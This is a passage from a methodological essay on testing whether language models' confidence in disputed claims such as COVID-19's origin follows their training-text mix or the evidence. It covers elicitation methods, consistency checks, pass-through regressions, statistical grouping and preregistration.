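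In a hypothetical example, an older corpus has 1,000 documents on a claim, 200 supporting it and 800 opposing it. A newer corpus contains the same documents plus 500 chatbot answers that call the question unresolved. Among documents that take a side, the supporting share is still 20%. But a third of all the documents now describe the question as open, and the newer base model's confidence in the claim might move from 20% toward 50%. A tester could easily mistake this shift for a change in public opinion.

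A base model trained on such text would also be a poor baseline for post-training. If it already hedged like an assistant, the difference between it and the finished assistant would understate how much post-training changes the model's responses to disputed claims.

As a rough check, a tester could give a base model a disputed question and measure the probability that its answer starts with a phrase such as "As an AI". A high probability would be a clear sign that the model had learned from chatbot answers, but a low one would be less informative because many published chatbot answers leave out such phrases. With an open corpus, the tester can also label the AI-written documents and calculate the text mix with and without them.

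The base models least likely to have learned from chatbot answers are those whose training text ends before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For the laboratory-origin claim, a model with a cutoff at the end of 2021 would qualify, but one with a cutoff at the end of 2023 could have learned from a year of ChatGPT's answers. No base model recent enough to cover the CDC's new page or the 2026 dietary guidelines could meet this condition. For those changes, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same recent text, with as much AI-written material as possible removed from one copy's corpus, and compare the copies' confidence.

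## Asking models how confident they are

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether COVID-19 began with a research accident, and it replies, "The question remains unresolved." The assistant may assign a probability near 50% to an accident, or favor one answer without much confidence. It may be reporting that experts disagree, or post-training may have taught it not to take sides. A change in any of these could make a newer model sound more or less cautious, so a tester has to ask about each one separately.

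### Four quantities behind a cautious answer

The sample questions in the table all refer to one statement: "The first human infection with the virus that causes COVID-19 came from an accident during research, including fieldwork."

| Quantity | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is true | What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that this statement is true? |
| Confidence in the model's own answer | Is this statement true or false? (After the reply: What is the probability that your answer is correct?) |
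| Estimate of expert agreement | What percentage of scientists who have published research on the origin of COVID-19 believe this statement? |
| Willingness to commit | Is this statement true or false? You may also answer "I'd rather not say". |

Without contradicting itself, a model could give the statement a probability of 20%, call it false with 80% confidence, estimate that 15% of the scientists believe it, and still decline to commit to an answer.

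Confusing the probability of a claim with confidence in an answer can reverse a result. Suppose two models are asked whether a research accident occurred, and the older one answers "false" with 60% confidence and the newer one with 80%. Confidence in the answer has risen by 20 percentage points, but the probability of a research accident has fallen from 40% to 20%.

Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models exam questions with an answer already filled in, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared as the model's own reply, by an average of 16 percentage points for token probabilities, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such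 as "high". To measure belief in a claim, the tester should therefore put the claim in the user's message and not ask the model to answer first.

Questions about evidence often also involve expert agreement. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) prompts models for the confidence level in a climate claim "based on the scientific consensus", on a scale that combines the strength of the evidence with the degree of consensus. If a newer model gave a lower rating, a tester could not tell whether the strength of the evidence or the degree of consensus had changed.

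*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that willingness to commit differs from confidence. The study first measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of them, though every question listed a correct answer. When its earlier confidence was 77%, it was about equally likely to answer or decline.

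In another model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers altered the internal activity associated with confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest. About two-thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence, and a quarter from changes in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence. A developer could therefore make an assistant decline more often without changing its beliefs. If an update raised the confidence threshold for answering from 77% to 90%, a model that was 80% confident would go from usually answering to usually declining.

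### The questioning procedure

The tester should turn web search off and keep documents out of the prompt, since an outdated document can change the answer. The tester should also ask each question in a new conversation, with the same short system prompt and, where the model allows it, the same reasoning setting. Otherwise an earlier answer or different instructions could affect the result.

Each proposition also needs several wordings because a model can report different confidence when asked equivalent questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models for their confidence in fixed answers, using three equivalent wordings. The second and third wordings changed the reported confidence by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points from the original, about as much as the text-mix explanation predicts for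 some claims in the earlier examples. Post-training may increase this sensitivity, since the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to wording than its base model in *Mapping from Meaning* (2025).

A negation should cover every alternative to the claim. "The first human infection did not come from a research accident" does this, while "The first human infection came from an animal at the Huanan market" leaves out other animal origins.

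Repeated samples show how much a model's answers vary by chance. Five wordings of the claim and five of its negation, each asked 20 times with a stated date and 20 times without one, would produce 400 answers per model. The tester should average the samples for each wording before averaging across wordings, so that a wording with many refusals does not count for less.

Refusals and answers with no usable number need separate counts, and an update can change the refusal rate. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave small open models five variants of each question and asked for a confidence figure each time. After one paraphrase, Mistral-7B gave a readable figure in less than 1% of its replies on two of the five question sets, though it did much better after other wordings. Dropping the unreadable replies without reporting them would leave an average based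 on a few unusual answers.

If the prompt gives no date, a model may treat its knowledge as current or answer more cautiously to allow for being out of date. The tester can measure how much this affects stated confidence by asking the same questions again with the same current date given to every model. The tester can also give an earlier date, such as December 2021, to see whether a newer model has learned how opinion stood then.

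Ahmed and colleagues' results on old documents suggest that giving the model only a date may not be enough. One of the prompts in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) also states that the model's memory ends on a given December 31 and that it must not use anything later. Another, in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), has the model restate the restriction and list relevant earlier events with their years before it answers. Even if such a prompt works, the answer is a newer model's reconstruction of the past, so the tester should not substitute it for an answer from a model trained in 2021.

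### Comparing token probabilities

For an open model, the tester can present the claim, end the prompt with "This statement is", and read the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next token. The model's confidence in the claim is then:

$$P(\text{claim}) = \frac{p(\text{true})}{p(\text{true}) + p(\text{false})}$$

The probability of each answer should include variants such as "True" with a capital letter or "true" with a space before it. If a base model gives "true" 12%, "false" 8%, and words such as "controversial" the other 80%, the formula gives 60% but uses only 20% of the probability. The tester should therefore also report the combined probability of "true" and "false", especially because post-training may change it.

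Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, depends on the formula used. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated it with and without dividing by the total for the valid answers, and the results differed by 15 percentage points on average. In the most extreme case, the error was 89 points without the division and 7 with it.

A model that reasons before answering may also start its reply with a word like "Let" or "The" instead of the answer. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for reasoning but still scored the first character of the reply, measured accuracy on one test fell by 72% to 88%. Scoring the final answers in the same replies recovered almost all of the loss. For such a model, the tester should read the token probabilities after the reasoning or, if the company does not release them, use the share of repeated samples that end in "true".

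Comparing a base model with an assistant also requires giving both the same prompt. Assistants normally receive questions in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins, but base models do not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of post-training from that of the template by testing each base model, then its post-trained version both in plain text and with the template. On average, post-training increased calibration error by 13 percentage points, and the template added about 3 more. A tester who compared only the base model with the finished assistant would attribute both increases to training.

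Stated percentages are a poor measure of a base model's confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six base models whether a given answer was right, stated percentages had an average calibration error of about 39 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the probability the models assigned to "true". A base model may continue the text with a plausible number that has little to do with the answer.

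Counting words of doubt would be no better. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained only on Classical Chinese texts. The model predicted real historical events much better than invented ones, but it used phrases such as "I do not know" in 8.3% of replies to familiar questions and 3.5% to unfamiliar ones. In the old texts, officials often began a confident answer with a formula of humility, and the model had learned this pattern. The difference between the two percentages comes from a single training run, so it is only suggestive. Still, a base model that learned from cautious news reports about COVID-19 might also reproduce their caution without being less confident in the claim.

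### Checking that the probabilities add up

The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 100%. If a model gives 40% to a research accident and 78% to no research accident, the total is 118%, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

Imel and Qi (2026) report this average total in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* for the small model Qwen3-4B, in a simulation where it updated its probabilities after seeing those of its neighbors. Its totals also exceeded 1 on 48 real fact-checking claims. In a controlled test of three small models, replacing a statement with its opposite caused errors two to ten times as large as the change caused by paraphrasing it, so testing with paraphrases alone would have missed most of the problem.

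The direction of the error can depend on the measure. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 480 statements and their negations. The probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The sums averaged about 0.74 for token probabilities and 1.05 for stated ones, and they differed from 1 by an average of 0.29 and 0.12 respectively. By token probability, the model answered "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. Comparing a base model's token probabilities with an assistant's stated ones could therefore produce a difference that post-training did not cause.

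Combining the two answers removes a general tendency to agree or disagree:

$$P_{\text{combined}} = \frac{P(\text{claim}) + 1 - P(\text{not claim})}{2}$$

Suppose the older model gives 30% for a claim and 70% for its negation, and the newer one gives 40% and 78%. Confidence in the claim seems to have risen 10 points, but the combined figure rises only from 30% to 31%. Almost all of the increase came from a stronger tendency to agree with any statement in the prompt.

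The formula makes the answers consistent but not necessarily accurate, since a model that always answered 50% would be perfectly consistent. When Imel and Qi fed combined answers back into their simulation, the final results were more accurate than those from the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models. The tester should therefore report the original answers too.

Requiring the probabilities to total exactly 1 would exclude almost everything. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), at most 0.21% of pairs of related statements had fully consistent probabilities, although small adjustments would usually have fixed the rest. Large and persistent failures deserve more attention. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports a 4.5-fold range in consistency among seven leading models and finds that persistent inconsistency on an item is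 a sign of error. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), inconsistent answers could mean either that the underlying beliefs break the rules of probability or that the measurement distorts them. In either case, a large change in the total between two models is a reason to distrust an apparent change in confidence.

### How well the measures work

Stated confidence can work well on simple factual questions. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They compared three measures by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

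| Measure | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability stated in a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement did worst because the models often repeated their mistakes. All three further answers matched the original for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Asking 20 times therefore measures how stable an answer is, not how likely it is to be true. With so few errors, small differences between the scores mean little.

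*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for four families of open models, which stated the highest confidence when they had made something up, with scores between 0.28 and 0.36. The models and questions differed from those in the TriviaQA study, so a tester cannot assume that a given model's stated confidence is reliable without trying it on questions with known answers.

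The accuracy of stated confidence also depends on how hard the questions are. Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit in May 2026 included MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option questions. Its five main models answered 16% to 29% of them correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. On easier tests, the gaps were smaller, and stated confidence was sometimes the lower figure. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to leading assistants.

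In April 2026, Zhao, He and colleagues investigated where inflated confidence arises inside two 3-billion-parameter assistants (*Wired for Overconfidence*). They took questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently, replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one, and compared the model's internal activity in the two versions. In some cases, the model's stated confidence fell sharply after the swap, and they used these cases to trace which parts of the model had raised it.

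A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced much of the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones, and the group was largely the same across three sets of questions. Cutting less than 0.6% of the model's internal connections removed 74% to 79% of that preference. Adjusting ten components reduced calibration error on one question set from 49 to 11 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and from 57 to 2 in Llama-3.2-3B.

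These results concern the models' confidence in their own wrong answers, not in disputed claims. But if larger assistants have a similar mechanism, a change in post-training could raise or lower stated confidence on many subjects at once. Control claims would reveal such a shift.

### Questions without known answers

Meyer and colleagues dropped one of their 100 questions, about the origin of French fries, because its answer was disputed. They also excluded claims whose truth changes over time. Both exclusions are sensible for a study of accuracy, but they leave out the claims most like the origin of COVID-19.

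Most of the training text about a trivia question probably gives the same answer, so a model's low confidence often means that it has learned little about the subject. On a disputed claim, a model could give 50% either because it has learned nothing about the dispute or because it has learned a great deal from both sides equally. The factual questions used to estimate each model's effective cutoff can also distinguish these two cases.

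Post-training can also treat trivia and unresolved claims differently. A developer can reward a model for stating high confidence when its trivia answer is right, but may reward its replies about unresolved claims for sounding balanced. The model could then be well calibrated on trivia and still have learned to answer near 50% for every controversy.

Models that handle trivia well can still do poorly on research questions with known answers. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave results from related experiments to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Both models ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well (AUROC 0.74 and 0.75), but their probabilities were so low that they were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. The prompt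 included the evidence, so the models misjudged it or failed to turn their judgment into an accurate probability.

For unresolved claims, a tester can check whether a model's stated confidence is consistent and stable, but not whether it is calibrated. A change in stated confidence can still be informative, as long as the tester does not treat "40%" as an accurate probability. Claims that were unresolved at both models' cutoffs but have since been settled would allow a partial check of calibration.

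### Whether models register the strength of evidence

A model might respond to the strength of evidence without being able to state it. Tayebi Arasteh tested this in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (June 2026), using 22 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including medical and reasoning models. The study collected 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources and sorted 20,611 of them into four grades of evidence: high, moderate, low and very low.

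For each claim, the study recorded the internal numbers the model had computed at the last token, called activations. It then trained a simple classifier to predict the claim's grade from these activations. Separately, it prompted each model to state the grade, first without examples and then with two examples of each grade.

| Result | Median across models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC from activations | 71.8 | 50 |
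| Accuracy from activations | 47.0% | 25% |
| Accuracy of stated grades, no examples | 22.2% | 25% |
| Accuracy of stated grades, with examples | 21.8% | 25% |

The activations contained some information about the grade in all 22 models, but the grades the models stated barely correlated with the correct ones. The results for stated grades without examples cover only 16 models, because the other six kept repeating one grade or did not follow the format. Larger models did no better on the activation test. In the Qwen3 family, the AUROC, which here runs from 0 to 100, fell from 75.7 for the smallest model to 70.4 for one with 14 billion parameters.

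The accuracy figures make the activations look more useful than they are. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded low, so always answering "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the median classifier. The AUROC is better evidence of a signal because it depends less on how common each grade is.

That signal came largely from the claims' wording. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim scored 78.9, higher than any model's activations. Adding the activations to the word-based scores lowered the result by 5.6 points on average. After adjusting for what the words predicted, the study found no significant relationship between the activation scores and the correct grades in any model.

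The signal also did not carry over from one grading system to another. A classifier trained on two systems and tested on a third scored 52.0, close to guessing. Scores on new clinical topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease, apparently because some topics came mostly from one source with its own style. Pushing the activations toward a higher or lower grade changed the models' expressed certainty no more than a random push did.

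When Tayebi Arasteh balanced true and false claims within each grade, the grade signal predicted truth no better than guessing, which suggests that it did not simply represent whether a claim was true. The distinction matters because a well-supported medical practice can later prove ineffective. But it is not firmly established, because the study itself had roughly assigned some of the grades in the balanced set, and a classifier could tell the sources of the high-grade claims apart by style.

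The failure of the stated grades is also weaker evidence than it looks. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports. The study graded each of these by how its trial's risk-of-bias score ranked against others in the database, and the top group received "moderate", never "high". The study would therefore have marked a model wrong for rating a large, careful trial as strong evidence, even though the ranking could not be inferred from the claim. Tayebi Arasteh also notes that other prompts or training might make the models' grades more accurate, and that the study tested no closed models.

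The study shows that finding a signal of evidence strength in a model's activations is not enough to prove that its confidence follows the evidence. The model may have learned only which words usually accompany strong evidence, so text that adopted the vocabulary of clinical trials might have the same effect on it as a new trial.

Asking successive models about the same sentence avoids part of this problem, because the wording stays constant. If confidence in the sentence changes, the cause must be a difference between the models. But the newer model's training text may describe the claim in more scientific language as well as report better evidence, and either could change its confidence. The experiment with invented disputes could separate these two effects by training some copies of the model on the same findings in different vocabulary and others on different findings in the same vocabulary.

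## Calculating the effect and interpreting it

Once a tester knows how confident each model is in a claim and what mix of text it learned from, the simplest way to relate the two is pass-through. This is the change in confidence, in percentage points, for each percentage-point change in the share of text supporting the claim:

$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\text{change in confidence}}{\text{change in supporting share}}$$

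At a pass-through of 1, confidence rises as fast as the share, as it would in a model that copied frequencies. At 0, confidence does not change with the share.

### A worked example

Suppose a claim has undergone a text-led change, and specialists rate the evidence for it the same at every date. The supporting shares come from the invented corpus that grew from 8,000 to 20,000 documents. A developer has released a base model and an assistant for each cutoff, with these invented levels of confidence in the claim:

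| Data cutoff | Supporting share | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| End of 2021 | 22.9% | 22% | 21% |
| End of 2023 | 32.5% | 31% | 21% |

From the first cutoff to the last, the share rises by 22.5 points, the base model's confidence by 19 and the assistant's by 1. The raw pass-through is therefore 19/22.5 = 0.84 for the base model and 1/22.5 = 0.04 for the assistant.

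Some of this change may have nothing to do with the claim. If confidence in the control claims rose by an average of 2 points in the base models and 1 point in the assistants, the tester subtracts those amounts first:

$$\frac{19 - 2}{22.5} \approx 0.76 \qquad\qquad \frac{1 - 1}{22.5} = 0$$

The supporting share is an estimate. Depending on which documents the corpus repeats, the final share in this example could be anywhere from 26.1% to 37.7%. The base model's adjusted pass-through would be 1.06 at the low end and 0.61 at the high end, and a tester who can't determine the correct share should report the whole range. The assistant's adjusted pass-through is 0 in every case, so the two versions differ whichever share is correct.

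Errors in classifying documents can also distort the adjusted figure. At the 10% error rate in the earlier example, the measured rise would be 18 points instead of 22.5, which would inflate the adjusted figure from 0.76 to 0.94. The tester should correct the shares before calculating the adjusted figure.

### A regression for many claims and models

With many claims and several families of models, a regression can estimate the pass-through from all of them at once:

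$$C_{im} = a_i + b_f + \beta S_{im} + \gamma E_{im} + e_{im}$$

Each term refers to claim *i*, model *m* or the family *f* that the model belongs to:

- *C* is the model's confidence in the claim, after subtracting the average change in the controls since the family's first model.
- *a* is the claim's own starting level, since some claims are more plausible than others at every date.
- *b* is the family's general tendency to give higher or lower figures than other families.
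- *S* is the share of the model's training text on the claim that supports it, and *β* is the pass-through.
- *E* is the specialists' rating of the evidence at the model's effective cutoff, say from 0 to 100, and *γ* is the change in confidence for each point of that rating.
- *e* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The tester fits the equation separately to the base models and the assistants, because a single fit would average two values of *β* that may be very different.

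In the worked example, the evidence rating never changes, so only *β* and a starting level need to be estimated. Before any adjustment for controls, the best-fitting line through the three points has a slope of 0.84 for the base models and 0.05 for the assistants, almost the same as the simple ratios. If the evidence rating had also changed, there would be three unknowns and only three data points, so the equation would usually fit perfectly, whatever the cause.

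Adding claims solves this problem only if they are of different kinds. If the text and the evidence rose together on every claim, the regression could not separate *β* from *γ*. It can separate them when the claims include both text-led and evidence-led changes.

The family term may also be too simple. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, 32% of the variation in scores came from models responding in their own ways to particular transcripts, beyond any general tendency to score high or low. A tester with several families should therefore give each claim a separate starting level in each family, so that the estimate of *β* depends only on how confidence changes within a family.

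The equation also assumes that each extra point of supporting text has the same effect, which may be wrong. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training the model Qwen3-8B on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model believed 8% of the facts after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. The last 400 documents per fact added only 4 percentage points, so a model that had already learned from thousands of documents might respond less to new ones.

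Share and quantity are hard to separate because they usually rise together. *Social Priors* (2026), which tests how descriptions of AI users affect a model's willingness to cooperate, replaced increasing amounts of ordinary web text with antisocial documents. This raised both the share of antisocial text and the number of different antisocial documents. In the worked example, the number of supporting documents also grows, from 800 to 6,500, as their share rises. The tester can account for this by adding a term for the total number of documents on each claim. Before relying on a straight line, the tester can check whether it fits by plotting confidence against share.

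### What the worked example supports

The simplest explanation for the numbers in the example is that the base model's confidence follows the text mix and post-training holds the assistant's confidence near 20%. Several other explanations would fit the same numbers.

The newer base model might be larger. In Krestnikov's mathematics corpus with equal numbers of correct solutions and random errors, the correct solution's share of the probability rose from 18.6% in models with 3.5 million parameters to 59.0% in models with 86 million. The smallest models scored lower partly because they spread probability over answers that never occurred in training. Even on a corpus without a false rule, they gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability. Controls with a similar starting confidence should remove much of the effect of size, but comparing models of equal size would be better.

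Newer text might also contain better arguments that the specialists' ratings missed. To find out, the tester could look at which claims the model became more confident in. *Same Text, Different Numbers* used this kind of check when DeepSeek's scores moved slightly further from the other models' after its training cutoff. The change was concentrated in subjective measures such as corporate culture. Sentiment scores, which knowledge of events after a call was most likely to affect, showed no such change, so the cutoff was probably not the cause. For the laboratory-origin claim, the tester could compare the model's confidence in an accident with its confidence in a biological weapon.

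The assistant's flat line may also be an effect of how confidence was measured. If the tester used token probabilities for the base model and stated percentages for the assistant, the difference between the results may come from the measures rather than the models. Stated percentages tend to cluster; in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, about 30% of the scores came with a stated confidence of exactly 0.80. If the assistant's answers clustered at 20% in the same way, they could hide a small rise. With an open model, the tester can use token probabilities for both versions.

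It's also possible that the new text raised the assistant's confidence and a change in post-training lowered it by the same amount. Applying identical post-training to all three base models would rule this out. If the assistant's confidence stayed near 20%, I would accept the simple reading.

### Other patterns

If confidence changes in both the base model and the assistant, the text mix probably affects both, and the relative size of the two changes indicates what post-training did. If post-training pulled every answer halfway toward 50%, the assistant's raw pass-through in the worked example would be 0.42, half of the base model's. If the two figures were equal, post-training would have had little effect on how confidence in this claim responds to text. However, changes in the evidence could also explain why both versions changed.

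**Neither moves.** This does not favor any explanation until the tester has worked out why the line is flat.

**If only the assistant's confidence changes,** the developer probably changed its post-training. Comparing two assistants with the same data cutoff would show how much such a change can affect confidence. But the measure of the base model's confidence may also be too weak to detect a change. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, OLMo 3's base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policy issues, and Pythia had none on four. The researchers attribute this to base models' difficulty in following instructions. An assistant that reasons before answering might also use something its base model learned but does not express in a one-word completion. The tester should first check that the base model's measured confidence changes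 in response to a large joint change.

**Confidence moves on evidence-led claims but not on text-led ones.** This result would best support the evidence explanation, provided the text-led claims had enough new text. In the regression, *γ* would be clearly positive and *β* close to zero. The model might still be responding to a few prominent announcements instead of the evidence they describe. For retracted papers, the tester could compare notices that only announce the retraction with notices that also explain what was wrong. A model that follows the evidence should respond more to the explanations. Movement only on text-led claims would instead favor the text-mix explanation.

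### Why a line might be flat

A model's confidence can stay the same when public controversy changes because post-training imposes a fixed rule, because the model has made a stable judgment of the evidence, because there was too little new text, or because the question used to measure confidence is not sensitive enough to detect a change. Each pair of these explanations requires a different check to tell them apart.

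| Possible reasons | Check | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or stable judgment | Put strong new evidence in the prompt | A judgment changes; a rule does not |
| Fixed rule or too little new text | Train the base model on many more documents, then repeat the same post-training | The assistant stays flat under a rule; otherwise its confidence moves |
| Fixed rule or insensitive question | Ask the same question about undisputed claims, some true and some false | A rule for disputed claims leaves these answers spread out; an insensitive question bunches them |
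| Stable judgment or too little new text | Train a copy on many more documents that repeat the claim without new evidence | A judgment holds; otherwise confidence rises |
| Stable judgment or insensitive question | Put weak evidence in the prompt, then strong evidence | A judgment changes more with strong evidence; an insensitive question gives the same answer |
| Too little new text or insensitive question | Ask about a claim on which the text and evidence both changed greatly | Confidence moves if the question works; otherwise it stays flat |

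Two of these checks require further training, which outsiders can't do with most commercial models. For those models, the tester can compare text-led claims whose supporting share changed a lot with others whose share changed only slightly. If confidence moves only for the claims with large changes, the flat lines are probably due to too little text.

Adding evidence to the prompt is the least demanding check, but a small change in the model's output is easy to misread. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates a model's belief from the amount of evidence behind it. The researchers gave models records of coin tosses, added 8, 16 or 32 new tosses, and measured the probability the models assigned to heads on the next toss.

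The more evidence someone has already seen, the less the same new evidence changes their estimate. Suppose one person has seen 2 heads and 2 tails, and another has seen 100 of each. Both estimate the chance of heads at 50%. After 16 more tosses with 12 heads, the first person's estimate rises to 14/20, or 70%, while the second's rises only to 112/216, or 52%. These 16 tosses are too few to show that the second person isn't following a rule of always answering 50%. If there were instead 1,600 more tosses with 1,200 heads, the second person's estimate would rise to 72%. A tester should therefore keep adding evidence before concluding that a rule is keeping an estimate fixed.

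The quality of the evidence should vary too, because the model might agree with whatever is in the prompt. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) describes several ways to weaken a set of evidence, such as removing about half of its sentences or adding sentences that contradict it. If the model's confidence rises as much with contradictory evidence as with the full set, the model is probably following the prompt without weighing the evidence. A change in the model's answer when the evidence in the prompt changes can rule out a rule that fixes the answer in all circumstances, but it can't show how the model weighed evidence during training.

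### Why more prompts do not replace more claims and models

If each of the six models in the worked example answered 400 questions, the 2,400 answers would measure each model's confidence precisely, but they would still cover only one claim and three training cutoffs. Asking another 10,000 questions about that claim would not show whether the result holds for other claims.

Biologists face the same problem when they play recorded calls to animals. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to such experiments with primates, explains that testing one animal 20 times gives a sample of one. Testing 40 animals with only two recordings supports conclusions about those two recordings, but not about the types of call they represent. Models are like the animals here and claims are like the recordings, so a tester needs a good number of both. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports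 that some brain-imaging effects became much smaller once the analysis treated the pictures or sounds in an experiment as a sample, probably because the experiments used so few pictures or sounds.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, gives a formula for how much information related answers lose:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 400 answers and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is about 200, so the answers carry about as much information as two independent ones. Adding claims helps much more than adding prompts. If the true pass-through varied between claims with a standard deviation of 0.4, an estimate from one claim would have a standard error of at least 0.4 however many prompts the tester used. With 16 unrelated claims, the standard error could fall to 0.1.

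The tester should first average the answers for each claim and model version into one figure, and then group the errors by claim and by version. Errors are related within a claim because it appears at every cutoff, and within a version because its quirks affect every claim. Propositions from the same dispute, such as the five about the origin of COVID-19, belong in one group. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of harmful behavior in models, treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. Counting the answers separately would have inflated one of its sample sizes more than a hundredfold.

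*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates what happens when researchers ignore such groups. The true standard errors were about 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as the reported ones. The paper also compares six real models on the same 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs appeared to differ, but only three did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Estimating one pass-through across all the versions avoids testing every pair.

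Grouping errors is not enough when there are few groups. A common rule of thumb is to have about 50. According to *GYROval*, with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

Having few changed claims is worse. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated comparisons between 100 untreated units and a few treated ones when the treatment had no effect. A standard 5% test found an effect 84% of the time with one treated unit and 15% of the time with five. The usual formula estimates the treated units' variation from the treated units alone, so with only one it estimates that variation as zero. Adding hundreds of control claims therefore can't make up for having only one changed claim. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that the cluster wild bootstrap, a popular resampling method, can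 also perform poorly with few treated groups.

A placebo test is often a better choice. The tester treats some of the control claims as if they were the changed ones, recalculates the effect for each possible choice, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. With one changed claim and 19 controls, there are only 20 possible choices, including the real one, so the smallest possible p-value is 5%. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) presents a test of this kind that performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups. The simple version above assumes that the changed claims would otherwise vary as much as the controls. Disputed claims may vary more, so some of the controls should be disputed too.

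### What to register in advance

Questioning a model costs so little that a tester can try many versions of an experiment and report only the one with the most striking result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move toward a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in choices such as the model family, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

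Before asking the main questions, the tester should publish a dated plan that includes:

- the claims, their kinds, the controls, and the estimated text shares and evidence ratings;
- the exact model versions, prompts, settings and number of answers;
- the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers;
- the regression, the grouping of errors and the main comparison, such as the difference in pass-through between base models and assistants on text-led claims;
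- the range of pass-through that counts as flat, such as −0.1 to 0.1;
- every earlier trial, including the prompts and models the tester tried and dropped.

A result that isn't statistically significant may just be imprecise, so the tester should call a line flat only if the whole confidence interval falls inside the range for "flat".

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes committing to a plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterward. The researchers tested 11 set-ups on 20 models, using two tasks in which the true effect was zero. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days across four companies, but a tester who needs a model from the same family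 with a later cutoff would probably wait longer.

This approach suits the test well because a new model is also trained on new text. The plan should predict the change in confidence, not its level, since the level may legitimately differ. If the next corpus in the worked example raised the supporting share by 4 points, then with an adjusted pass-through of 0.76, the predicted rise in the base model's confidence would be about 3 points, on top of any change in the controls. A rise that small would be hard to detect in a single claim, so the prediction should cover many claims.

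### The objection that text is evidence

Most people can't check the studies behind a scientific claim, so they reasonably rely on experts. If many experts change their minds, the change is evidence even for someone who never sees their data. A model whose confidence rises as more documents support a claim might therefore be following the evidence. In that case, the distinction between *β* and *γ* would be artificial.

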